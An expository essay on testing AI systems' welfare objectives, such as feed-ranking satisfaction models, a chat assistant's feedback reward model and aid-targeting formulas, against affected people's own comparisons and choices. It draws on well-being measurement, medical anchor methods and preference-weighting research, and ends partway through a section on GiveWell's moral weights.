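# Testing the welfare objectives of AI systems against affected people's own comparisons

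## What a welfare objective is and what it means to test one

A welfare objective is a measure of people's well-being that developers train or tune an AI system to raise, or use to judge the system afterwards. It might be a satisfaction rating, a well-being score or a poverty index. A system can raise the number without making anyone better off, so the measure needs validation, which means checking that it tracks well-being. An obvious check is to ask the people affected to compare their life now with their life before, one option with another, or one household with another. The question is how much these comparative judgments can establish about the measure.

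The engineering association IEEE, which also writes technical standards, published a welfare objective for AI in May 2020. Its *Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2020), usually called IEEE 7010, gives its overall intent as a positive outcome for human well-being. It defines well-being broadly, as lasting physical, mental and social flourishing, with people's economic needs met and the natural environment thriving. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the group that drafted it, explain the procedure in their paper *IEEE 7010*. An organisation interviews users and others whom its system might affect, and picks indicators from twelve domains, such as health, work, community and satisfaction with life. It records a baseline for those people and for a statistically similar population, and measures again once people have used the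 system. Then it changes the system in response to the results and repeats the process. The interviews help to choose the indicators, but the organisation judges the system by how the indicators change.

A more ambitious proposal would put well-being inside the AI system's own objective. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, score six dimensions of flourishing (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary) and add them up with weights that sum to 1:

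F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

The AI system would then maximise R = αΠ + βF, where Π is the usual target, such as profit or engagement, and α and β are the weights on Π and F. Ruan and colleagues say they have not calibrated the weights on data or run a field trial, and they do not offer the formula as a ready-made reward function. They also want safeguards so that a gain in one dimension cannot hide an unacceptable loss in another.

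A test of such a formula compares the change in F with the affected person's own judgment of whether she is better off. Suppose the six weights are equal, and an AI system that schedules shifts raises a worker's financial score by 3 points and lowers her relational score by 2. F rises by a sixth of a point, but she says she is worse off. We can't tell from F alone whether the weights are wrong for her, one of the two scores is wrong, or she has misjudged her own situation.

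### Three systems

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training Meta's chat assistant, Meta AI, partly on users' ratings. A reward model, which scores replies during training, predicts how likely a user is to give a reply a "love" reaction. Its training data were a million conversations, a hundred thousand of which had such a reaction. Under this objective, a user is better off with a reply that they would love. Users loved encouraging messages, messages that closed the conversation on a good note, and factual answers they believed to be correct. The reward model often gave its highest scores to warm farewells, and it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Its developers judged it useful only for tone and style.

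A feed can rank videos by predicted satisfaction, using a model trained on survey answers. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company asks randomly chosen viewers of its short-video feed one question, which is how well a video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers group the answers into two categories and train a model to predict which category any viewer's answer would fall into for any video. Videos with a high predicted score move up the feed, and those with a low score move down. Meta describes the score as the probability that the user is satisfied with the video, though the question was about interests.

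*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses viewers' own reports of satisfaction on the Chinese platform Kuaishou. Once viewers have watched seven seconds or half of a video, they may be asked "Are you satisfied with this video?" and can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those get a click, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. The model has to estimate satisfaction for all the other views. In this system, being better off means being pleased with the video on the screen. Li and colleagues chose this measure as the most direct reading of a viewer's experience, but it leaves out effects that take longer to appear. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) lists the mismatch between slow changes in well-being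 and fast optimisation among the main difficulties of designing AI for well-being.

The remaining example is a model that selects households for aid. A government has money for only some poor households and can't measure what every family consumes. It therefore uses a proxy means test, a formula that predicts consumption from things an official can easily observe, such as the roof or the number of children, and pays the households with the lowest predictions. In this system, being better off means consuming more. Unlike the assistant and the feed, it doesn't use anyone's opinion of their own life. It also ranks people against each other, which affects what evidence could test it.

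### Validation without a gold standard

Researchers can check a person's reported height with a tape measure. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, points out that no such gold standard exists for a person's evaluation of their own life, because nobody else can see it. Researchers have to judge the accuracy of self-reports of well-being from indirect evidence.

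They usually begin with reliability, which is whether the measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. In one study that Lucas reports, people rated their life satisfaction at the start of an interview and again about an hour later. The two ratings correlated at 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In surveys that follow the same people for years, the estimated reliability of a single life-satisfaction question is around 0.67 to 0.75. That is decent for one question, but the answers are still far too noisy to judge whether a particular user gained half a point.

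A measure can be reliable without being valid, like bathroom scales that always read five kilos heavy. In *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, Lange and Grünbaum (2023) ask whether well-being is the best explanation of the scores or whether they could be an artefact of the instrument. One kind of evidence for validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing, known as convergent validity. In a meta-analysis that Lucas cites, people's ratings of their own well-being correlate at about 0.42 with ratings by others who know them. The measure should also be uncorrelated with things that have nothing to do with well-being, such as general intelligence.

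The Kuaishou team ran a check of this sort on its feed. Viewers who answered "dissatisfied" went on to engage with that video less than they did with videos on average, and those who answered "satisfied" engaged more. Li and colleagues take this as good convergent validity. But they use a questionnaire because behaviour is a noisy and biased stand-in for satisfaction. Agreement with behaviour shows that the answers aren't random, but not that they capture what behaviour misses, and if the agreement were perfect the questionnaire would be pointless. Meta's evidence has a different gap. In a trial with over 10 million users, the survey-based ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.84%, which shows that the system meets its target more often but not whether the target is the right one.

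A measure is less likely to pass a test of prediction by accident. If low life satisfaction reflects a life that is going badly, it should predict suicidal behaviour, and Lucas reports that it does. Job satisfaction likewise predicts who quits. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, also reports that answers to such questions correlate with people's later health, education and employment.

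Validating a measure of well-being by its correlations requires a theory of well-being to predict them, and that theory may be wrong. Lange and Grünbaum give an invented example. A researcher believes that students' well-being consists in developing their higher capacities, and builds a scale of self-discovery to measure it. The theory predicts that high scorers will spend more time with friends, but they spend less. A rival scale, which measures the balance of pleasant over unpleasant states, correlates better with life satisfaction, income and social life. By the usual logic of validation, the researcher now has some reason to doubt both the scale and the theory, and has to decide which to revise.

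Comparative judgments are one more measure that a welfare objective should agree with. They are also self-reports and have their own errors, so they don't provide the missing direct measure of welfare.

### What people can compare

People can make four kinds of comparison, and they don't all suit the same system.

| Comparison | Example of a question | What it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Now against before | Are you better off than before you had this assistant? | The assistant and the feed; for aid, whether the money helped |
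| Option against option | Which of these two feeds would you rather have? | The assistant and the feed |
| Own household against another | Is your household poorer than the one next door? | The aid model's ranking |
| Other people's households against each other | Which of these two families is poorer? | The aid model's ranking |

Asking someone to compare their life now with their life a year ago is different from asking them to score their life at both times and subtracting the scores. IEEE's *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)* notes that researchers use the Cantril ladder, a scale from 0 for the worst possible life to 10 for the best, to ask people about their past and future as well as their present. A woman might have put herself on rung 6 last year and again today, but now place last year's life on rung 4. Subtracting her scores gives no change, while her own comparison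 gives a gain of two rungs. Her life may have improved and her feelings then returned to their earlier level. A 6 may now mean something better to her than it did last year. Or she may remember last year as worse than it was. Much of the dispute over welfare measures is about which of these explanations is true, and how often.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) offers a usable design for having people compare options directly. Participants helped to construct a feed meant to support some part of their social media use. They then said whether they preferred it to a baseline feed, chose between pairs of posts, and approved or rejected posts one by one. For each pair, the researchers could check whether the feed also ranked the chosen post higher. An assistant's users could compare two replies in the same way. But developers already train language models on this kind of pairwise choice,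 and when a system has learned to win such comparisons, winning more of them adds little independent support for its objective. A choice made in one sitting also reflects only what a person wants to see or read, and is weak evidence of what a year of it would do to them.

Unlike the other examples, the aid model ranks households, so only comparisons between households can test it. A family that receives money will probably say it is better off than before, even if the model passed over ten poorer families to reach it. Asking the family to choose between cash and food helps show what to give, but not who should receive it. People who compare their own household with others know their own circumstances best, but they have a reason to exaggerate their poverty when aid depends on the answer. Neighbours who order the whole village from poorest to richest (a community ranking) have less to gain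 for themselves, but they don't know every household's circumstances.

### Evidence or authority

The claim that these judgments are *evidence* about people's welfare is easy to confuse with the claim that they *settle* it. A doctor who asks where it hurts treats the patient's answer as good evidence, but an X-ray might still show that the problem is elsewhere. Someone who asks a friend whether she enjoyed a film would normally take her answer as settling the question.

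The difference matters when a measure and a judgment conflict. If judgments are evidence, either the measure or the judgment may be wrong and the conflict calls for further inquiry, whereas if judgments settle the matter, the measure has failed. IEEE's introduction to well-being metrics gives an example in which recorded crime falls, yet residents feel no safer, or even less safe. The crime figures are the better guide to the chance of a burglary, and the residents may be mistaken about it. But it's hard to see what could overrule the residents on whether fear is spoiling their evenings. We can't determine from the crime figures or the survey which of these, the risk or the fear, counts as their welfare.

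Subjective well-being is by definition a person's own evaluation of their life, but Lucas denies that self-reports of it are "unimpeachable". People misremember how they felt, give weight to irrelevant things, struggle to turn a feeling into a number, or choose not to answer honestly. So someone could have complete authority over how well her life is going and still give a misleading answer on a form.

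Some philosophers would reject this kind of test from the start. Lange and Grünbaum describe methodological non-naturalism, the position that argument and counterexample, not survey data, decide what well-being consists in. Someone who holds this position and concludes that well-being is flourishing will think a satisfaction scale measures something else, even if the two correlate closely. They would also discount people's comparative judgments, however many were collected, unless their argument had already given those judgments a role. Testing can still be useful, but it can only persuade people who accept in advance that the results bear on the question.

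Four views differ on what should decide whether a welfare objective passes. On the first, it passes if the people affected judge themselves better off than they were. The second goes by which option people choose when they can have either, and the third by whether life-satisfaction scores rise. The fourth gives priority to objective conditions such as health, income and freedom. For example, *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) proposes a scorecard for AI systems based on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's "capabilities approach", which looks at what people are actually able to do and be.

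These can give different results for the same person. Suppose a man has used a new feed for a year. He says he is better off than before he had it, so the feed passes by his own comparison. But when offered both feeds he takes the old one, so the new feed fails by his choice. He rates his life at 7 out of 10, as he did a year ago, so his life-satisfaction score shows no effect. He also sleeps an hour less each night, which anyone who puts health first will count as harm.

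## The case for testing it by people's judgment of whether they are better off

The man in that example says he is better off with the new feed than without it. Some people think his judgment is the right test, because only he has lived his life both ways. The engineers who built the feed know what he watched and for how long, but not what his evenings were like before he had it or what they are like now.

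John Stuart Mill turned this thought into a principle in *Utilitarianism* (1863). To explain how one pleasure could be better than another in kind and not just in amount, he said the better pleasure is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both clearly prefer. He called these people the "only competent judges" and treated their verdict as final, with the majority deciding if they disagree. Mill applied the rule to whole ways of living as well as to single pleasures. He thought it also held for amounts, since only people who have felt two pains can tell which is sharper.

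But the judges must know both ways of living equally well and be equally capable of enjoying both. Mill thought people often lose the capacity for demanding pleasures when their work and company don't exercise it, and then settle for the pleasures they can still enjoy. Suppose the man used to read in the evenings and can no longer concentrate on a book. He has lived both ways, but by this standard he is no longer a competent judge of whether the feed improved his evenings. The judges' verdict also covers only how agreeable a way of living is, not its morality or consequences, so it couldn't show that the feed won't harm his health ten years from now.

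### Why comparing is easier than rating

Answering "better" requires a person to remember last year and rank it against this one, while answering "7" requires her to decide what a 7 means. Köke and Perino (2017), in *For "better" or "worse"*, write a reported score as f(u(A)), where A is the person's situation, u(A) is how highly she ranks it, and f is her rule for turning that ranking into a number. Subtracting last year's score from this year's reliably shows how she ranks the two years only if neither u nor f has changed in between.

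They give two reasons to doubt that f stays the same. Nothing on the form explains what the fifth of seven categories means, so people make up a rule on the spot and may not remember it a year later. Seven categories are also too few for all the situations a person can rank. Suppose a woman who rates her life at 6 out of 7 gets a better job, and a year later moves out of a damp flat. If she moves up to 7 for the job, she has no higher number left for the move, and if she saves the 7, her rating doesn't show that the job improved her life. If she were asked instead to compare her life before and after each change, she could answer "better" both times.

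Köke and Perino accept that a score may be a good measure of how intensely someone feels satisfied. They object only to inferring from it which life she prefers. Their argument is therefore more persuasive to people who think welfare is having the life one wants than to those who think it is a feeling.

Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, add that psychologists have found comparisons more accurate than absolute ratings for many kinds of judgment. They also show that the usual scale is coarse. Life satisfaction typically rises by about 0.4 points, and often less, for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income. Doubling someone's income therefore adds about 0.28 points (0.4 × 0.69), and gaining a full point would require about 12 times the income (e^(1/0.4)). A 20% raise adds about 0.07 points, too little to report in whole numbers, though most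 people who got one could say that they were better off.

Asking people whether they are better off also respects their own judgment. The woman who rated her life at 6 in both years never said that nothing had changed; a researcher inferred that by subtracting one rating from the other. When the subtraction conflicts with her own answer, Kaiser and Prati see good reason to prefer her answer, since research on subjective well-being is supposed to be guided by people's own evaluations. The question also requires only one interview, after the event, so a company that never surveyed its users before releasing an assistant can still ask them whether they are better off.

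### The anchor method in medicine

Medical researchers have used people's comparisons to interpret scores for more than three decades. A treatment might lower the average pain score by 0.6 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and a doctor needs to know whether patients would care. What the doctor needs is the minimal important difference, which Devji, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the credibility of anchor based estimates of minimal important differences*, define as the smallest change in a measure that patients perceive as important. The usual way to find it goes like this:

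1. Patients fill in a questionnaire before treatment.
2. Some weeks later they fill it in again. They also answer an anchor question, such as whether they feel better, the same or worse than before, and by how much.
3. The researchers check that changes in the score correlate with the answers. Devji and colleagues look for a correlation of at least 0.5.
4. The researchers then find the change in score that goes with a small but important improvement. They can average the changes of patients who answered "a little better", or look for the cutoff that best separates the patients who felt better from the rest.

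Hui, Shamieh and colleagues (2015), in *Minimal clinically important differences in the Edmonton Symptom Assessment Scale*, applied the method to 796 patients with advanced cancer. The patients rated ten symptoms at a first clinic visit and again about three weeks later. At the second visit they also said whether each symptom was better, about the same or worse. For all ten symptoms, the best cutoff was a one-point change in either direction.

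The cutoff sorted patients moderately well. Its sensitivity, the share of patients reporting a change whose score had moved at least a point in that direction, ranged from 59% to 85% across the symptoms. Its specificity, the share of the other patients whose score had not moved that far, ranged from 69% to 85%. So for the symptom with the lowest sensitivity, about four in ten patients who reported a change had no matching change in their score. The scale uses whole numbers, so this method could not have found a threshold below one point. Other methods put the threshold for improvement at 0.8 to 2.2 points. According to *A comparison of the prevalence of dry mouth and other symptoms* (2024), which used two versions of the same scale in a palliative care unit, researchers still haven't agreed on a threshold for single symptoms.

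Combined scores are closer to what a welfare objective for AI would look like, but they are harder to interpret. Hui, Shamieh and colleagues (2016), in *Minimal Clinically Important Difference in the Physical, Emotional, and Total Symptom Distress*, examined total distress in the same 796 patients on a scale of 0 to 90. The best cutoffs were 3 points for improvement and 4 for deterioration, which suggests that patients were slower to notice getting worse. But a calculation based on changes within patients gave 5.7 points for improvement and 2.9 for deterioration, which suggests the opposite. How much more a loss should count than a gain, judged by the anchor question, therefore depends on the method used.

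Researchers nonetheless use these thresholds to interpret their results. In *Palliative Video Consultation and Symptom Distress Among Rural Inpatients* (2025), a randomized trial, the two groups' total distress differed by 4.2 points after a week. That was above the threshold of 3 to 4 points, though the difference in how much the groups had changed narrowly missed statistical significance. Researchers can use the threshold only to judge whether an effect is big enough to matter, and they still have to show that the effect exists.

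The anchor question needs checking too. Patients can often remember how they felt up to four weeks ago, but over several months they are more likely to confuse how much they have changed with how they feel now. Devji and colleagues therefore want the answers to correlate with both the starting score and the later one, and appreciably more with the change in score than with the later score. A correlation of 0.55 with the change would not be enough if the answers correlated at 0.60 with the later score, because that would suggest patients were mostly reporting how they felt when asked. Only 3% of the studies in the team's inventory had evaluated these correlations, so for most published thresholds based on such questions, readers can't tell whether patients were judging change.

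A developer could copy the procedure almost unchanged. The shift-scheduling system in the earlier example raised a worker's flourishing score by a sixth of a point. The developer could score several hundred workers before and after, ask them whether they are better off, and see whether people who gained a sixth of a point say "better" more often than people who gained nothing. If they don't, the gain is too small to claim as an improvement. If even people with large gains say "worse" as often as "better", there is a problem with the formula or with the answers.

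The method can't show which. Devji and colleagues assume that researchers have already shown the questionnaire to be valid, and use the anchor to find out what a given change in its score means. People who want to use comparisons to validate a welfare objective are relying more heavily on the anchor question than medical researchers do, so they need evidence that the answers themselves are sound.

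### How well comparisons track life events

Kaiser and Prati provide the most direct evidence. They used surveys that asked the same people to score their satisfaction and to compare the present with an earlier time, and checked which answer was more closely related to what had happened to those people in between.

Their largest source was the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same people every year. Between 1997 and 2009, with one year missing, participants rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and also said whether they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same as a year ago. This produced about 150,000 answers to each question. The researchers then ran two panels on Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants. In one, 1,006 people answered twice, a year apart. In the other, 640 people answered up to four times, three months apart.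 These panels replaced the three-way comparison with a scale from −3 (much less satisfied) to +3 (much more satisfied).

For each sample, Kaiser and Prati calculated how much of the variation in people's answers could be explained by events such as a birth, a bereavement, a new job or a change in income.

| Sample | Period compared | Variance in score differences explained by events | Variance in direct comparisons explained by events |
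|---|---|---|---|
| British Household Panel Survey | 1 year | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| First online panel | 1 year | 3.2% | 13.4% |
| Second online panel | 3 months | 2.4% | 11.9% |

Events explained 4 to 12 times as much of the variance in comparisons as in score differences. But they left more than 86% of the variance in comparisons unexplained in every sample, and the table can't show how much of that is error and how much is real change with other causes.

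Part of the gap comes from noise in the differences between scores. Most people's lives don't change much in a year, so subtracting one year's score from the next removes most of what the two have in common and keeps the errors of both. If each score has reliability r, and one year's scores correlate with the next year's at ρ, the reliability of the difference is (r − ρ)/(1 − ρ). The spread of the scores in the British panel implies a ρ of about 0.59. Lucas reports a reliability of 0.67 to 0.75 for a single life-satisfaction question, so only about 20% to 40% of the variance in the differences would be real change.

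Some events also moved the two measures in opposite directions. When Kaiser and Prati coded both as −1, 0 or +1, having a baby was associated with a rise of 0.25 in the comparisons and a slight fall, 0.03, in the score differences. New parents tended to say they were more satisfied than a year ago while giving scores no higher than before. More precise scores wouldn't remove this conflict. Whether someone concludes that the baby made the parents better off or made almost no difference depends on whether they trust the comparisons or the scores.

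The comparisons did not do better in every case. The two methods differed little for satisfaction with housing and with romantic life. In the British panel, once the other events were held constant, a given change in income went with about the same shift in both measures. In the online panels, though, income changes were much more strongly related to the comparisons.

Kaiser and Prati also cite earlier analyses of British panel data, in which 37% of the people whose score had not changed said they felt better or worse than a year before. A developer who relied on score differences would record no effect for any of them. Some of these people will have misremembered the previous year or answered carelessly, so the figure doesn't show that all of them were right.

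The comparisons did about as well as the scores on other checks. When people in the second online panel answered the same questions at the start and end of one survey, their answers correlated at 0.81 for comparisons and 0.87 for scores. Comparisons were slightly less correlated than scores with whether the person was having a good day (0.12 against 0.17 in the first online panel, and 0.19 against 0.24 in the second).

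A company still should not count its system as a success just because most users say "better". In the British panel, the average comparison was positive (0.12 on a scale from −1 to +1) while the average score fell very slightly. Klemm (2022), in *Well-being Changes from Year to Year*, found the same pattern in German data. If people tend to say that life has improved whatever happens, an assistant with no effect would pass. The company would need to compare its users' answers with those of similar people who did not have the assistant. Kaiser and Prati say that researchers have yet to assess the question in randomized trials of measures meant to improve well-being. Their own participants were all British adults.

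### What a given rate of agreement means

Suppose a developer checks a metric against a few hundred people's comparisons and finds that the two agree 74% of the time. This may be a good result for the metric, even though it can look mediocre.

Take a set of pairs of states, such as a person's life last year and this year, and assume that in every pair one state really is better. The metric picks the better one 90% of the time and people pick it 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the metric is no more likely to be wrong on the pairs that people get wrong. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

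0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Even a perfect metric would agree with these people on only 80% of pairs. A metric that is right on 90% of pairs would be right where the people are wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all pairs, and wrong where they are right on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. A developer who changed this metric to match people's answers whenever they disagreed with it would make it worse in more than two thirds of those cases.

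This doesn't vindicate the metric, because a metric that was right 80% of the time and people who were right 90% of the time would also agree on 74% of pairs. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a separate estimate of how often people err, and asking them the same question twice can provide one. If people are right with probability p, and make their errors independently each time, they give the same answer twice with probability

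c = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, that is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. Working backwards, a developer who observes c = 0.68, and can assume that people do better than chance, calculates

p = ½(1 + √(2c − 1)) = 0.8

and can then find the metric's accuracy m from the rate of agreement A:

m = (A + p − 1)/(2p − 1) = (0.74 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 0.9

The estimate is less precise than it looks. With 400 separate pairs, sampling error alone gives A a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. Dividing by 0.6 widens that to about 7 points for m, even if the developer knows p exactly. As people's accuracy falls towards 50%, the divisor approaches zero and the margin grows until their answers can no longer test the objective.

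The calculation also goes wrong if people repeat their mistakes. A woman who remembers last year as worse than it was will probably say "better" both times, and so will someone who recalls the answer she gave ten minutes ago. If this raises the rate of consistent answers from 68% to 82% while people are still right only 80% of the time, the developer would estimate their accuracy at 90% and the metric's at (0.74 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 80%. The developer would then be attributing some of people's errors to the metric. Repeating a question within one survey, as in the online panel, is a good way to catch careless answers but rarely reveals false memories.

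Errors that people share with the metric, by contrast, make it look better than it is. Suppose half of the metric's mistakes fall on pairs that people also get wrong. Both are then wrong on 5% of pairs and both right on 75%, so they agree on 80%. The formula gives the metric an accuracy of (0.8 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 1, although it still gets one pair in ten wrong. If people got wrong every pair that the metric did, agreement would rise to 90%, though neither would be more accurate.

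The metric and people's comparisons are likely to share errors when the metric is built from people's ratings. A user who has just had a warm exchange with an assistant may both rate it highly and say that her life has improved, and a bad mood would make both answers more negative. Asking for the comparison on another day, away from the product, would remove some of this shared error. It would not help when two states are so close that both people and the metric tend to misjudge them.

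### Whether the argument is circular

Kaiser and Prati show that people's comparisons are good by demonstrating that they follow objective events. If a developer builds a welfare objective out of income, employment and health and finds that it agrees well with people's comparisons, this adds little support for the objective. Researchers accepted the comparisons partly because they agreed with these same measures, so the developer should have expected roughly this result. If the objective and the comparisons disagree, the test against events gives no reason to trust the comparisons over the objective.

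Using events as the benchmark also assumes that well-being changes with them. If most people felt much as before within a few months of a promotion or a divorce, an accurate measure would be only weakly related to the past year's events, and the flat scores would be correct. According to Kaiser and Prati, Einar Hardin instead treated the scores as correct when he compared the two methods for job satisfaction in 1965, and he dismissed the comparisons as unreliable because they differed from the scores. Two researchers who repeated the exercise in 1973 reached similar conclusions but acknowledged that it could not show which method was better.

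Another worry is that people may infer their answer from events without consulting their feelings. A man who remembers his raise, for example, may conclude that he must be more satisfied. Kaiser and Prati call this conjecture "perfectly reasonable", but reply that people may construct an ordinary satisfaction score in the same way. In the online panels, they asked about satisfaction before mentioning any events. This avoids prompting people, but they may still think of a raise on their own. If people do infer their answers this way, a developer would learn little from their comparisons that payroll records wouldn't show.

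The defence is that the method can first be tested on a few clear cases, as a shopkeeper can test a pair of scales with a known weight before weighing potatoes. Nearly every theory of welfare agrees that losing a partner or a job usually leaves people worse off. In the British panel, people's comparisons moved in the expected direction after both, and by a lot after bereavement (0.52 on the scale from −1 to +1). The same question can then be used to judge changes whose effect nobody knows, such as a new feed. The cases that establish the method are different from those it is meant to decide, so the argument is not circular. It does assume that people who can tell that a bereavement made their life worse can also tell whether a feed did. The effect of a feed is probably much smaller, and people are more likely to get small differences wrong.

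The circularity is most serious when the objective is made of the same things as the benchmark, as with the consumption that a proxy means test predicts. It hardly affects a model that predicts which replies users will love, because that model isn't built from births, jobs and bereavements. Shared error is the greater danger for such a model, since the same user supplies both the reaction and the judgment meant to check it.

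## The case for testing it by people's choices between options

People can want things that don't make them feel better. A woman may move back to look after her father, expect to be more tired and no happier, and still prefer that life. On the preference view, the move makes her better off because it gives her the life she wants. A welfare objective is right, on this view, if it ranks options as the affected people would, counting everything they care about and not just how satisfied they feel. Researchers can test this by describing two options to those people and asking which they would rather have. Unlike asking people whether they are better off than last year, this works for options that nobody has tried yet, such as two designs for an assistant.

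### How often people choose less happiness

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, the preference view would make little practical difference. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested this on 2,699 people in the United States. One question was a choice between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed 6. Most participants said both which option would make them happier and which they would choose.

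The two answers agreed 83% of the time, and the disagreements followed a pattern. Among patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 12% thought they would be happier with more sleep but chose the better-paid job, while only 1% did the reverse. Careless answers alone would not produce such a one-sided split. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, where little but enjoyment was at stake, the two answers conflicted only 5% of the time.

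Students' choices conflicted with their expected happiness more often in the kinds of decision that students had listed as important in their own lives. Among Cornell students who expected a difference in happiness, 35% thought they would be happier following their interests but chose the more practical career. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped to explain such choices, though expected happiness was by far the best single predictor. A careers assistant tuned to maximise expected happiness would therefore suit most people, but would steer about a third of these students away from the career they would choose.

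### From choices to weights

Choices can also show how much each part of life should count. In the shift-scheduling example, the worker gained 3 financial points and lost 2 relational ones. The equally weighted formula showed a gain, but she said she was worse off.

A researcher could offer her either 2 more points for relationships or some number of points for finances, with everything else unchanged. She chooses the 2 relational points over 3 financial points, but chooses 5 financial points over the 2 relational points. When offered 4 financial points, she can't decide. Each relational point is therefore worth about two financial points to her. The system gave her 3 financial points but took away 2 relational points, which are worth about 4 financial points to her, so she lost overall and the equal weights were wrong for her. This assumes that losing two points matters to her as much as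 gaining two, and that the value of a point stays the same over such small changes.

Real people are less consistent, so researchers estimate the weights from many choices. In the model that Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, use, the probability that she takes the relational gain is

P = Φ[(ln R + ln(Δr/Δf))/σ]

Here R is the value of a relational point divided by the value of a financial one, Δr and Δf are the relational and financial gains offered, and σ measures how inconsistent her answers are. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. With R = 2 and σ = 0.5, she would choose the relational gain over 3 financial points 72% of the time, over 4 points 50% of the time and over 5 points 33% of the time. The researcher sees only her choices and estimates R and σ from them.

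Benjamin and colleagues used people's choices between options to study 126 aspects of life. They recruited 3,358 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and collected over a million choices. Participants rated their own level of each aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between changes of 1 to 8 points from those levels. The main estimates come from 574,282 choices by the 896 people who covered all 126 aspects.

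Family well-being, financial security and health ranked highest. A point on one of these aspects was typically worth 5 to 20 times as much as a point on the average aspect. For parents, a point on their children's health was worth 67 times the average. A point on the standard questions about happiness and life satisfaction was worth only 1.6 to 2 times the average, and social status ranked near the bottom.

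The ranking is more trustworthy than the figure of 67. Nobody faced a trade of more than 8 points to 1, so the model's estimate of such a large ratio comes from combining many smaller comparisons. But the order hardly changed when the researchers measured changes in standard deviations instead of points. It also depended little on the question format. When the researchers asked people directly how much they would give up for each aspect, the answers correlated at 0.93 with the logarithms of the estimates.

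These results are a problem for using life satisfaction as the whole of a welfare objective. If a satisfaction score reflected everything these parents wanted, a one-point gain in their children's health would have to raise it by more than 30 points out of 100, which is hard to believe. Either the score leaves out much of what they want, or they misunderstood the question. They may have misunderstood it, because it's hard to imagine becoming more satisfied with your life while nothing else in it changes.

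The importance of children's health also raises a problem for the preference view. Parents want their children to be healthy for the children's sake, not only because it makes their own lives better. An objective that counted a child's health in the child's score and again in the parents' would give more weight to children with devoted parents than to orphans. A developer who uses preferences to measure welfare has to decide which preferences are about the person's own life.

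To test weights estimated this way, the developer needs to leave some of people's choices out of the estimation, preferably choices between whole options such as two work schedules, and check whether the objective predicts them.

### Choosing how well-being is distributed

Developers usually average the scores of everyone their system affects. We can use people's choices to test whether they would also rank outcomes by the average. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, tested this with 300 people in the UK. They described five lives, which participants typically rated at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for life satisfaction, and asked participants to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

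In one personal gamble, participants could keep a life at 6 or accept a medical risk that would lead to 8 or 4. They then chose as policymakers between putting everyone at 6 and putting some people at 8 and others at 4, without knowing which group they would be in themselves. The researchers started with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome and lowered it until the participant accepted. If p is the chance at which someone is indifferent, and U is the value she places on each life, then

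U(6) = pU(4) + (1 − p)U(8)

which means that falling from 6 to 4 matters (1 − p)/p times as much to her as rising from 6 to 8. The median ratio was 2.2 in the personal gamble and 6.1 in the policy one. The typical participant would therefore accept about a 1 in 3 chance of the worse life for herself, but only about 1 in 7 for society.

In gambles that did not involve death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality, and neither tendency was related to their politics. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45, but judging by these choices, people would find it just as good if everyone scored the same, somewhere between 5.69 and 6.99, depending on the type of gamble and how the researchers combined the answers. A feed that made contented users slightly happier and miserable ones more miserable could raise the average and still produce a result that most of these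 participants would reject.

People may be this cautious partly because they give tiny risks too much weight, since some of the gambles involved probabilities as low as one in a million. When Cooper and colleagues corrected for this using a typical estimate from earlier research, the gap between the average and the equally good level shrank from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74. They note that the correction is itself a value judgment, because it treats people's stated caution as a mistake.

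### Weighing cash against lives

The charity evaluator GiveWell has drawn on affected people's choices to help set the weights in the welfare measure it uses to compare charities that save lives with charities that give poor families cash. In 2019 it paid IDinsight, a research and advisory organisation, to interview about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya.

The interviewers in GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) used two main methods. They asked people what they would pay for a medicine that cut the risk of death over ten years from 20 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. The average for a child under five was about $204, which implies a value of roughly $41,000 per life saved (204/0.005). The interviewers also asked people to choose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme would save six young children and give $1,000 each to five families,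 while the other would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families.

The table shows how many people's consumption would have to double for a year to be worth as much as preventing one death.

| Source of the weights | Death of a child under 5 | Death of someone older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's own weights, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Willingness to pay for medicine | 143 | 118 |
| Choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |

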